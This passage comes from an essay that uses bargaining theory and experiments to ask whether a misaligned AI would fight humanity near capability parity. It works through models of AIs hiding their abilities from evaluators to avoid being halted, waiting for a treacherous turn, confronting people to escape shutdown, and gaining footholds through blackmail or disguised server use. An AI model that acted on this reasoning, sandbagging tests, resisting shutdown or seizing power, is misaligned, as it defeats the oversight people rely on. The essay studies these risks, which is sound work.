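Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, did adjust the deal to the players' strength. They recruited 288 students in Munich. Each student played 30 rounds for a prize of 549 points, with a new partner every time. Players who had to fight bought effort. In nearly equal pairs, one paid 4 points per unit and the other paid 5. In very unequal pairs, they paid 2 and 7.

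Half the students received a proposed split of the prize, which they could accept or reject. The proposal gave the stronger player 305 points in nearly equal pairs and 427 in very unequal pairs, so that both players would gain equally by avoiding a fight. The other students each named the share they wanted, without knowing their partner's demand. If the two demands added up to more than 549, the pair fought.

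| How players could avoid a fight | Conflict between near-equals | Conflict between unequals |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (Kimbrough and colleagues) | 40% | 63% |
| Proposed split adjusted for strength (Herbst and colleagues) | 34% | 36% |
| Players named their own demands (Herbst and colleagues) | 27% | 53% |
| Own demands, with a suggested split (Herbst and colleagues) | 32% | 51% |

When the proposed split reflected the players' strength, the power gap had no significant effect on conflict. This agrees with the economist Donald Wittman's 1979 argument that a change in power should alter the terms of a settlement but not the chance of reaching one. When players had to work out the terms themselves, conflict was about twice as common between unequal players as between equal ones.

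One reason is that near-equals had an obvious way to divide the prize. They asked for half in 67% of cases, and almost half of the pairs split it evenly. Very unequal players asked for half in only 13% of cases, and fewer than 1% of pairs split the prize evenly. But the lack of an obvious split can't be the only cause of conflict between unequal players, because suggesting one to them hardly reduced their conflict rate. They may have disagreed about what was fair.

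Weaker players also asked for a lot. In very unequal pairs, 89% of their demands exceeded the 122 points that the adjusted split would have given them, although two thirds of the weaker players offered that split on a take-it-or-leave-it basis accepted it. When very unequal players reached an agreement on their own, the weaker player got 178 points on average, compared with about 3 from fighting. The stronger player got 312, slightly less than the average of 319 from fighting.

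As in the other experiment, near-equals wasted more in each fight. Among players who named their own demands, near-equals spent a total of 306 points per fight and unequals spent 228. But this time, unequals fought often enough to waste more overall. Their average waste over all rounds works out at about 121 points, compared with about 82 for near-equals.

### Who starts the fight?

In the coin experiment, stronger players made most of the refusals. With the adjusted split, weaker players made most of them, turning down the offer in about a third of cases, compared with about a tenth for stronger players. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some weaker players minded being worse off than their partner and were willing to lose points for a small chance of finishing ahead. They compare this to the "desperado effect", a biologist's term for the idea that an animal that always gives way to stronger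 rivals will always lose, so it may do better to take a risk.

Further tests showed that fighting depended heavily on the offer. When Herbst and colleagues proposed an equal split to near-equals, the weaker player rejected it only 8% of the time, but the stronger did so 35% of the time. They also offered some pairs a split designed for a different balance of power. Near-equals offered the lopsided split often fought, because the weaker player rejected it 62% of the time. Very unequal players offered the nearly even split also fought often, because the stronger player rejected it 45% of the time. In an earlier experiment that they describe, players of equal strength fought 24% of the time when offered an equal split and 55% when offered 70–30. However, these players had just won a contest as allies, which may have affected what they thought was fair.

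These results support Powell's view that strength matters mainly in relation to the terms on offer. If humans offered a misaligned AI the same terms, such as continued obedience and an off-switch, however capable it became, they would be like someone proposing the nearly even split to a much stronger player.

The experiments leave out much of what makes real conflicts dangerous. The players risked only a few dollars or euros, and the laboratory enforced every deal. The experimenters also told the players exactly how their strengths compared. That left little room for disagreement about the odds, which was the main reason to expect close rivals to fight. Many of the Munich students tried out possible levels of effort on an on-screen calculator, which gives a rough idea of what they expected. In very unequal pairs, the stronger players put their own chance of winning at about 60% and the weaker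 players put theirs at about 42%. Both thought the match was closer than the 78% and 22% that theory predicted, but their estimates were almost consistent with each other, since they added up to about 100%.

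## How well could humans and AI judge each other's strength?

Humans and a misaligned AI would have to estimate for themselves how their strengths compared, and a mistake could rule out a deal that both preferred to fighting. Goldstein thinks mistakes are especially likely in this case and gives seven reasons why the result of such a war would be hard to predict.

### Why the result is hard to predict

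Developers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers into a percentage chance of winning a war. Broader measures have the same limitation. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154 on an index that combines capabilities into one number, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158. The score is precise enough to rank the model against others, but it would be of little use to a general estimating the odds of winning a war.

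Some tests have also become too easy. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, the original version of this benchmark mostly no longer works for the strongest models. METR has also reported that the skills models need for AI research are advancing quickly and getting harder to measure.

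Two of Goldstein's other reasons concern the lack of precedents. Human enemies have often fought before, sometimes over the same territory, but humans and AI would have no earlier war to learn from. Their first war might also be mainly a struggle over information and computer networks, unlike most past wars. The two sides also differ physically. Biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on an AI, and an AI could make decisions in nanoseconds.

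The last two reasons are about how AI works. Developers train models instead of writing out the models' strategies, so they have little insight into how a model would pursue a goal. Models also sometimes behave in surprising ways in unfamiliar settings.

These problems would affect humans more than the AI, because an AI trained on much of what people have written would know a good deal about armies, power grids and governments. But unlike states, humans can run copies of their possible opponent through thousands of tests before any conflict. How much they learn depends on whether the AI does its best in those tests.

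### From uncertainty to disagreement

Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone doesn't make two sides disagree. Suppose both sides think the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Both then put its chance at 50% overall, and they can make the same deals as if they knew the match was even. Bargaining can fail when one side learns more than the other. If the AI discovers that its chance is really 80%, and a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, it will insist on at least 64%, but humans will still concede at most 60%.

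He gives three reasons to expect disagreement. One is that humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence in different ways. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because different methods could make both sides too cautious as easily as too bold. Suppose each side's estimate of the AI's chance of winning contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and a deal fails only if the AI's estimate is more than 25 points higher than the humans'. Deals would then fail about 12% of the time. If each side also overrated its own chance by 10 points, the figure would rise to about 41%, so overconfidence on both sides is more dangerous than a difference in method.

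Goldstein's second reason is that humans would probably be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents, and leaders who see them only as obedient tools may treat their own victory as certain. In the bargaining model, such leaders would concede at most a fifth of the pot to avoid the damage of fighting. The AI would demand more than that as soon as it thought its chance of winning was above 25%. Until something changed the leaders' minds, the two sides would reach no deal, either at parity or after the AI had become stronger. The danger of conflict would therefore stay high well past parity.

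The third is that both sides have reasons to bluff. Bluffing is common in human conflicts too, but Goldstein argues that it could have a larger effect between humans and AI because there is so little reliable knowledge to check a bluff against.

### No single level to match

AI's abilities are very uneven in late 2026, whereas the idea of a moment of parity assumes that they rise together. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Yet Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, did work at least as good as a human professional's on only 41.3% of the real paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's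 announcement of 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That weakness may not last, since the best agent scored only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025).

If an AI is stronger in some areas than in others, its chance of winning a conflict depends on which areas it has to win. Suppose it would have a 90% chance of winning a struggle over computer networks and a 10% chance of winning one over power stations and data centres. If the two results were independent, its overall chance would be 9% if it had to win both and 91% if winning either were enough.

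The two sides might also disagree about which struggle would decide the war. If the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the networks will be decisive, it puts its overall chance of winning at 66%. If humans think there is only a 30% chance of that, they put the AI's chance of winning at 34%. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, this 32-point gap rules out a deal, even though both sides agree about who would win each kind of struggle.

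In this example, the disagreement is 0.4 times the difference between the AI's chances of winning each kind of struggle. If the AI had an even chance in both, there would be no disagreement, even though the two sides would be perfectly matched. If it had a 99% chance in one and a 35% chance in the other, the disagreement would be about 26 percentage points, even though the AI would be a two-to-one favourite if both kinds of struggle were equally likely. The risk from this source would therefore be highest when the AI's abilities were most uneven, which could be before or after parity.

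### Can models predict their own success?

Many animals seem to decide whether to quit a fight based on their own condition, without comparing themselves with their rival. The closest measured counterpart in AI is how well a language model predicts whether it will succeed at a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Claude models were improving.

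In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for each job it accepted and completed, and lost $1 for each one it accepted and failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. After failing some jobs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing.

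All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so the problem was their estimates. This is close to the bargaining model's assumption that sides reason well from wrong estimates of the odds. Many of the larger models were also risk-averse. That would partly offset overconfidence, because a risk-averse side will accept a smaller but certain share to avoid a gamble.

Longer tasks produced larger errors. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks and had other agents built on the same models judge whether the finished work was correct. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. These models made their predictions before starting.

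| Model | Study | Predicted success | Actual success | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Kaddour and colleagues | 73% | 35% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Kaddour and colleagues | 77% | 22% | 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kaddour and colleagues | 61% | 27% | 34 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Suvarna and colleagues | About 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | Suvarna and colleagues | About 77% | 55% | 22 points |
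| Qwen3.5-9B | Suvarna and colleagues | About 80% | 42% | 38 points |

The three models in the second study made fairly similar predictions, so GLM-5.2 was more accurate largely because it succeeded more often. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On a harder set of tasks, all three models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further.

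If errors like these carried over to a fight, and humans knew the true odds, an AI that overestimated its chances by 13 points would still leave room for a deal when war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, but one that overestimated them by 34 to 55 points would not. No one knows whether the errors would carry over. Programming tasks involve no opponent, and these studies didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

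An overconfident AI would also tend to attack too early, when it was likely to lose. Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge limits the current danger from several kinds of misaligned behaviour for this reason, but they warn that AIs' self-knowledge could improve quickly. Overconfidence could therefore make fights more common but humans less likely to lose control.

Training can improve an AI's predictions of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating a confidence that matched whether it then completed a simulated household task. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. After training, the model's confidence at the first step predicted which tasks it would fail, but was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the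 same task. The model also learned from nearly 2,900 practice attempts, and an AI could not fight that many wars with humanity to learn its chances of winning.

Simulated wars might take the place of real ones in teaching each side to judge the other's strength, but lessons from one setting may not apply in another. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. Training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. On questions unlike those in training, however, the models' confidence mostly reflected how consistently they would choose the same answer, so a model that always picked the same wrong answer was very confident. The first war between humans and AI would be very unlike anything in an AI's training, so an AI might be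 confident in a wrong estimate of its chances because it consistently reached that estimate.

Two sides can also agree and both be wrong. When the three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues predicted results before any work had begun, they all made the same forecast for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. When they were told to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared forecasts were correct. Agreement matters more than accuracy for avoiding a war. Humans and an AI that made the same mistake about the odds could still reach a deal, but the deal could collapse if only one of them got better information.

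### Hiding strength

A newly moulted mantis shrimp bluffs by acting strong. An AI that wanted better terms from humans might do the same, but one that they could still switch off might gain more by seeming weak.

Mohseni analyses this second kind of bluff in a game separate from the main bargaining model. An AI is either highly capable or weak, and either aligned with humans or misaligned, and its capability is independent of its alignment. Humans see the result of an evaluation and decide whether to halt the AI. A weak AI can only look weak. A highly capable one can show its ability or hide it, which leaves it worse off. If it hides its ability, evaluators detect this with probability η (eta).

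The result needs three conditions:

- Humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable.
- Highly capable AIs are not too common.
- Hiding costs the AI less than (1 − η)V, where V is what the AI gains if humans let it continue.

In every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all highly capable AIs then hide their ability, whether or not they are aligned. They hide it because humans would certainly halt them if they showed it and might otherwise let them continue. Humans let AIs with low scores continue because most of them really are weak.

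Suppose that 20 out of 100 AIs are highly capable and that 6 of those 20 are misaligned. Humans gain 1 unit from running a weak AI and 2 from a capable aligned one, but lose 10 from a capable misaligned one. Running a capable AI therefore yields an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 units, so humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If all 20 hide their capability and evaluators catch a fifth of them, 16 get through along with the 80 weak AIs. A low score then lowers the chance that an AI is highly capable only from 20% to about 17%. Humans gain about 54 units, compared with 80 if every AI had been honest.

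In this example, the evaluators catch four AIs, and on average 30% of them are misaligned, the same proportion as among all capable AIs. Catching an AI hiding its ability is therefore no evidence that its goals are bad. Aligned AIs have slightly more reason to hide, because they also value the benefit people would get from letting them continue.

This result depends on how Mohseni's game defines an aligned AI, which is one that gives some weight to human welfare but still wants to continue for its own sake. The definition excludes an AI that puts honesty first or accepts people's right to switch it off. The result also assumes that humans cannot judge an AI's goals separately from its ability. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt AI should not depend on capability alone, because such a rule would give every capable AI a reason to hide what it can do.

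Better detection would make low scores more reliable and give AIs less reason to hide their capabilities. If evaluators caught 90% of the AIs that tried to hide, a low score would lower the probability that an AI was highly capable from 20% to about 2%. Hiding would also be worthwhile only if what the AI gave up by hiding was worth less than a tenth of V.

Mohseni notes that researchers can already make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. But to do this convincingly, a model must predict its own performance accurately. Barkan and colleagues argue that an overconfident model aiming for a particular low score would score even lower than intended, probably by enough for evaluators to notice. Training that improved a model's predictions of its own performance could therefore make deliberate underperformance harder to detect.

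Parity would be especially dangerous if an AI successfully hid its abilities, because humans would not know that it had matched them. The AI might correctly think it had a 50% chance of winning while humans, trusting its low test scores, put its chance at 10%. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides were fighting over, those estimates would be too far apart for a deal. The AI could not correct the humans' mistake without giving them a reason to halt it.

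### Does openness help?

Even if ignorance of each other's strength causes wars, making strengths public may not always reduce the danger. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) found that the effect depends on what the information reveals. Their model is of two competing developers, which may be firms or states, and the danger in it is an accident caused by the technology they are racing to build, not a war between humans and AI.

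Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. More safety makes a disaster less likely but lowers the developer's performance in the race. If developers learn that they are close in capability, both reduce safety to get ahead, whereas learning that they are far apart makes them compete less and lets them be more careful.

The pattern is clearest in an extreme case that Armstrong and colleagues studied in 2016, in which the developer that performs even slightly better always wins. Their model uses "enmity", on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how bad it is to lose to the other side. When both developers' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 89% for a lead of 0.1, 44% for a lead of 0.5, and zero for a lead of 0.9.

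Armstrong and colleagues found that a race between developers could be more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Emery and colleagues show that this holds only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. In their main example, knowing each other's capabilities becomes more dangerous at about the point where a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. When luck plays a larger part, this knowledge makes the race safer, because developers who know they are far apart become much more careful. The race is never more dangerous when developers don't even know their own capability than in the other two cases.

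Being closely matched thus has opposite effects in a race and in a negotiation. Two developers who learn that they are nearly equal have a reason to try harder, like the equally strong sides in Tullock's contest. A human government and an AI that learned this would have less to disagree about, so they might reach a deal more easily. But openness could also reveal that the AI was about to overtake humans, giving humans a reason to attack while they were still ahead. And if the AI's developer published test results showing its strength, rival developers would also learn how close they were.

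## At what level of capability would a misaligned AI choose to fight?

Even an AI that knew its exact chance of winning, p, would have to decide whether p was high enough to fight. That would depend on how much it wanted to win, what would happen if it lost, and how well it could do without fighting.

### The attack threshold

Let W be the value the AI places on winning, L the value it places on losing and B the value it places on peace. An attack is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average, so the AI does better to attack if

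p > (B − L) / (W − L).

If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, the AI attacks when p > B, where p is its chance of winning and B is the value it places on peace. An AI that values peace at 0.1 attacks once its chance of winning passes 10%, while one that values peace at 0.8 waits until that chance passes 80%. Parity, meaning a 50% chance of winning, is the threshold only for an AI that values peace at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory.

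Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* divides these values further. An AI may object to things it would have to do to win, such as lying or killing, and it may particularly want to avoid a failed attempt. In one example, an employee could hack into her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with $10 million. Her choice depends partly on how much she likes her job, how much she minds stealing, and how she feels about life on the run or getting caught.

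Such attitudes can move the threshold a long way. Suppose an AI values peace at 0.5, so it would attack if its odds of winning were better than even. If its dislike of the necessary methods takes 0.3 off the value of winning, the threshold rises to 71%. If it doesn't mind the methods but values failure at −1 instead of 0, the threshold is 75%. If both apply, it is 88%.

The classic arguments about AI takeover mostly leave out these complications. Carlsmith thinks this is because they assume a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. If an AI is almost certain to win, its attitude to failure hardly matters. If it also has many ways to win, it can probably find one that doesn't violate its scruples. It then attacks if it even slightly prefers victory to peace.

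Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has succeeded. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's essay, points out that this plan would look much less attractive if it carried even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, its threshold for attempting a takeover is a 99.9% chance of success.

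One commenter on that post expected misaligned AIs to value the best peaceful option at very close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. By the formula, such an AI would attack even at very poor odds, unless it particularly feared failure or expected its odds to improve. Much of the disagreement about when AIs would attack is therefore about B, how much they could get peacefully.

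### How a peak in the middle could arise

A varied population of AIs can produce a peak in failed attacks at parity, even if no individual AI treats parity as special. If their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of AIs willing to attack at any given p is p. A fraction 1 − p of those attacks fail, so the chance of a failed attack is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, and the chance of a successful one is p².

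| AI's chance of winning (p) | Chance of an attack | Chance of a failed attack | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 21% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 70% | 21% | 49% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 81% |

Failed attacks peak at parity, but total attacks and takeovers keep rising past that point. Anyone who judged the danger by the number of failed attacks would think it was falling just as successes began to outnumber failures. Fights in which humans resist could also become rarer when p is high, as in the example of the armed robber.

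The peak is at exactly 50% only because the thresholds are evenly spread. The next table compares three populations. The share of AIs willing to attack at a given p is √p where thresholds are mostly low, p where they are evenly spread, and p⁴ where they are mostly high.

| Share of AIs that would attack at even odds | Where failed attacks peak | Chance of a failed attack at the peak |
|---|---|---|
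| 71% | p = 33% | 38% |
| 50% | p = 50% | 25% |
| 6% | p = 80% | 8% |

Impatient or desperate AIs would thus cause many failed attacks well before parity, and cautious ones would cause a few well after it.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect risk to rise with capability. More capable AIs are more likely to end up working against their developers without anyone noticing, people will give them more freedom to act, and they will be better at seizing power. The post's rough guesses, which assume developers make no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment, put the risk on a par with a 0.25% chance of takeover for AIs that triple the speed of AI research, 5% for AIs that speed it up tenfold, and 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate it fully.

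These guesses measure harm in units of takeover, so they are compatible with a peak in failed attacks. But if the first reason is right, the peak comes later. For example, if the share of AIs that are misaligned rises in proportion to p, and their thresholds are evenly spread, the chance of a failed attack is proportional to p²(1 − p), which is highest when p is two thirds.

The peak at parity disappears if a single AI gradually grows stronger and attacks as soon as p, its chance of winning, passes its threshold. Of 100 such AIs with evenly spread thresholds, ten attack during each ten-point rise in p. Nine or ten of the attacks made when p is below 10% fail, compared with about five of those made between 45% and 55% and hardly any of those made above 90%. Failed attacks are therefore most common when p is lowest. A peak at parity requires AIs at each level of strength to decide anew whether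 to attack, as they might if developers kept replacing models with new ones whose thresholds were unrelated to those of the old models.

### Waiting for better odds

An AI that is growing stronger could also choose to wait. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. Early disobedience would lead people to shut it down or retrain it, whereas good behaviour might persuade them to give it more power. If AIs reason this way, there will be few attacks near parity, and people may wrongly conclude from this that the AIs are safe.

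How long an AI should wait depends on how fast its odds are improving and how likely it is to be removed in the meantime. Suppose that it cares only about eventually winning, that p rises by g each month, and that people shut it down with probability s each month. An attack now is worth p. Waiting a month is worth (1 − s)(p + g), so it should wait as long as

p < g(1 − s) / s.

Suppose a misaligned AI's chance of winning a fight rises by one percentage point a month. If it has a 1% chance of being shut down each month, it waits until its chance of winning is 99%. It attacks at 49% if the monthly chance of shutdown is 2%, and at 19% if the chance of shutdown is 5%. An AI whose chance of winning rises faster waits until that chance is higher. If it rises by five points a month and the monthly chance of shutdown is 5%, the AI waits for 95%.

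Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that expects to grow quickly and to stay in operation. Carlsmith notes that the AI must also stick to its plan instead of later abandoning it for other priorities, and must care about results far enough in the future to use the power it gains. An AI that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to acquire extra computers, let alone take over the world.

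Even a patient AI could attack too soon if it overestimated its chances. Suppose it waited until it believed it had a 90% chance of winning, but its estimate was 40 percentage points too high, as some models' estimates of their success on programming tasks have been. It would then attack at parity, with a real chance of 50%.

### Attacking at poor odds

An AI that expects its developers to replace it has little reason to wait before acting. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) describes the first misaligned AIs capable of long-term planning as being in a desperate situation, because people could modify them or shut them down at any time. He expects them to try to escape or ask for more freedom, since they would be too weak to seize power.

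Saklakov's model shows how the fear of shutdown affects the choice. The AI gets one unit of reward for each time step in which it runs. If it stays under human control, people shut it down with probability s at each step. If it confronts them, it gives up the current step's reward and pays a one-off penalty C, but then runs forever. It values a reward one step later at γ (gamma) times as much as one now. The values of the two options are

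peace: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − s))

confrontation: γ / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, peace is worth about 50.3 to the AI and confrontation is worth 99 − C, where C is the penalty for confrontation. The AI therefore does better by confronting people if C is less than about 48.7, or almost 49 steps' worth of reward. A more short-sighted AI, with γ at 0.9, values peace at 9.2 and confrontation at no more than 9, so it stays under human control even if there is no penalty.

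Saklakov also proves that if the AI loses nothing by confronting people, no stable peace is possible, because either it attacks or people foresee the attack and shut it down first. Every confrontation in his model succeeds, so the model can't show whether conflict is likeliest when the two sides are closely matched.

A small change turns it into a model of the attack threshold. Suppose a confrontation succeeds with probability p, failure means immediate shutdown, and there is no penalty. Confrontation is then worth 99p when γ is 0.99.

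| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of peace | Chance of winning needed to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2% |

The 51% threshold in the second row is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. As shutdown becomes more likely, the AI should be willing to fight at worse odds, because it has less to gain from peace. Frequent shutdowns could lead to more failed attempts but not necessarily more takeovers, since they also leave each AI less time to prepare.

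In a discussion of the post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, one commenter argues that an AI of about human ability would be more likely than a stronger one to try to kill everyone soon, because people would pose a greater threat to it. The commenter argues that a powerful enough AI would only have to damage society enough to stop people interfering, and would then be in no hurry to kill the survivors.

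There are two good replies to the case for early attacks. An AI that can escape quietly, hide its abilities or bargain has better options than an open attack with a 10% chance of success, and those options make peace more valuable to it. Replacement also matters less to an AI if its successor will pursue the same goals. A model with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would lose little if it were replaced by a better model with the same goal.

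### Trade between near-equals

According to AISafety.info, an AI of roughly human strength would probably make deals. In the comments on his post, Barnett explains why, using the example of an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. If it had roughly human-level abilities and resorted to theft or violence, it could easily be locked up or switched off, and would then make no paperclips. If it could own property and trade, it could buy paperclips instead.

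The bargaining model gives this argument some support. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, an AI that peacefully gets half of them should wait until its chance of winning is above 62.5%, but one that gets only a tenth should attack once its chance is above 12.5%. Trade therefore prevents an attack at parity only if the AI's share has grown with its strength.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that trade doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. His example is an AI that could double its expected wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If it would lose everything if caught and double its present wealth otherwise, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it has now. In theory, it could offer not to start the pandemic in return for money, which would leave both sides better off. But that would be extortion, and once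 people had paid, the same AI or another could soon demand more. An AI able to start a pandemic secretly also might not be able to threaten one openly.

Barnett answers that this would be a bad plan while people still control most of the physical world. A pandemic would disrupt the economy, and unless it killed everyone, the survivors would retaliate. This is a reasonable objection to an attack people could trace, but Byrnes's AI acts because it might not get caught. Closely matched capabilities could therefore discourage open war without discouraging secret attacks.

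### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs with no more than human skills could defeat all of humanity because there could be so many copies of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

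Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first need somewhere safe to run, because people could try to switch their computers off. They might pay or blackmail people to rent property for them, or make it appear that a company's servers were doing normal work. Until then they would mostly behave well, just as potential rebels avoid doomed local uprisings and wait until they can all act together.

If he is right, p could be high while each AI is only as capable as a skilled person. p could also jump, because the computers used to train a system could start running millions of copies of it as soon as training ended. If its developers chose to run that many, the AI population might pass parity with humans in weeks.

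But the size of the population is uncertain. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and noted that a later date would make the population larger, which implies that an earlier date would make it smaller. A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* suggests that the first human-level systems might think fifty times more slowly than people, because someone will spend a huge amount to train one long before it can run at a decent speed. At that rate, 300 million copies would do the work of 6 million people.

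However many copies there are, another reply applies. A commenter on the post *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* argues that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the level of technology. An army with muskets might easily conquer archers but not another army with muskets. By the time millions of AIs could conspire, people might have millions of other AIs defending them. Those defenders would help only if they didn't join the conspiracy. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among companies and governments would be little protection if AIs had more in common with one another than with the people they worked for.

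### An AI that no longer needs people

Barnett argues that as AIs grew stronger, they could harm people more easily but would gain less by doing so. Hunter-gatherers almost never obstruct anyone else's plans, so almost nobody has a reason to attack them. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them. Similarly, AIs would have less reason to remove people who no longer controlled much.

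Suppose the AI is certain to win, people hold a fraction h of all resources, and a war would destroy a fraction d. Peace gives the AI 1 − h and war gives it 1 − d, so it should attack only if h is greater than d. If people hold 1%, the AI does better to attack when a war would destroy 0.5%, but not when it would destroy 2%. Barnett is right that the amount the AI could take shrinks as people become less important, but the damage they can do probably shrinks too, and nobody knows which would shrink faster.

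People might also suffer without being attacked, as wild animals do when someone clears a forest. Barnett expects people to do better than wild animals because they can negotiate and trade, and might enhance their own abilities. He also thinks AIs might adopt norms that protect weaker agents, since every AI may one day be weaker than its successors. Byrnes doubts that such norms would last. He argues that human norms are stable because almost everyone cares about following them, and that a society of AIs without that motive would resemble one in which nearly everyone was a sociopath. A deal might not protect people either. If they had no chance of winning, the AIs could offer them a painless death in return for not resisting, and both sides would prefer this to war.

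The post *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that an AI might still have reason to kill powerless people, because they could try to build a rival superintelligence. Taking them apart for materials sounds easier than watching all of them well enough to stop every attempt.

In Mohseni's main model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people receive enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ, which measures its independence from people. An AI that cares nothing for people gets θ if it takes everything, and 1 − x if it gives them a share x and keeps their help. It will therefore give up at most 1 − θ, so people can keep less as the AI becomes more independent.

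Suppose that people need 20% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that can produce 70% of its full output alone will give up as much as 30%, so an acceptable deal exists. An AI that can produce 90% alone will give up at most 10%, so no acceptable deal exists. The AI's overall capability doesn't directly affect whether there is a deal, because it multiplies the output both with and without one.

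People can also gain leverage by threatening damage. If they could destroy a fraction c of the AI's potential output, the AI would give up at most

1 − θ + c.

For an AI that is 90% independent, a c of 15% raises the limit to 25%, which is more than people need. For a fully independent AI, only c matters, so people can keep their 20% only if they can do more than 20% damage. If the damage they can do stays fixed while the AI's potential output grows tenfold, c falls to a tenth of what it was, so the outcome again depends on how fast h and d change relative to each other.

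Leverage over an AI makes a good deal for people possible but not certain. Mohseni finds that an AI with enough bargaining power will give people only what it takes to keep them working, or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better for them. This could leave people worse off than before AI, even if the AI depended on them completely. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another, so only people who control something it can't get elsewhere have leverage.

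Once both kinds of leverage are gone, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni considers two more hopeful cases of lasting relationships between unequal partners, but neither relationship survived once the stronger partner stopped needing the weaker one. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their job. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Economic growth could reduce the share of resources people need, but an AI that gained nothing from people would still have no reason to provide even a small share.

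The model doesn't include the probability of winning a war, so it can't show at what level of capability fighting is most likely. It predicts that human welfare starts to fall when dependence and bargaining power shift, which could happen before or after military parity. An AI that could get nearly everything through bargaining would also have little reason to attack.

### Which outcome does most harm?

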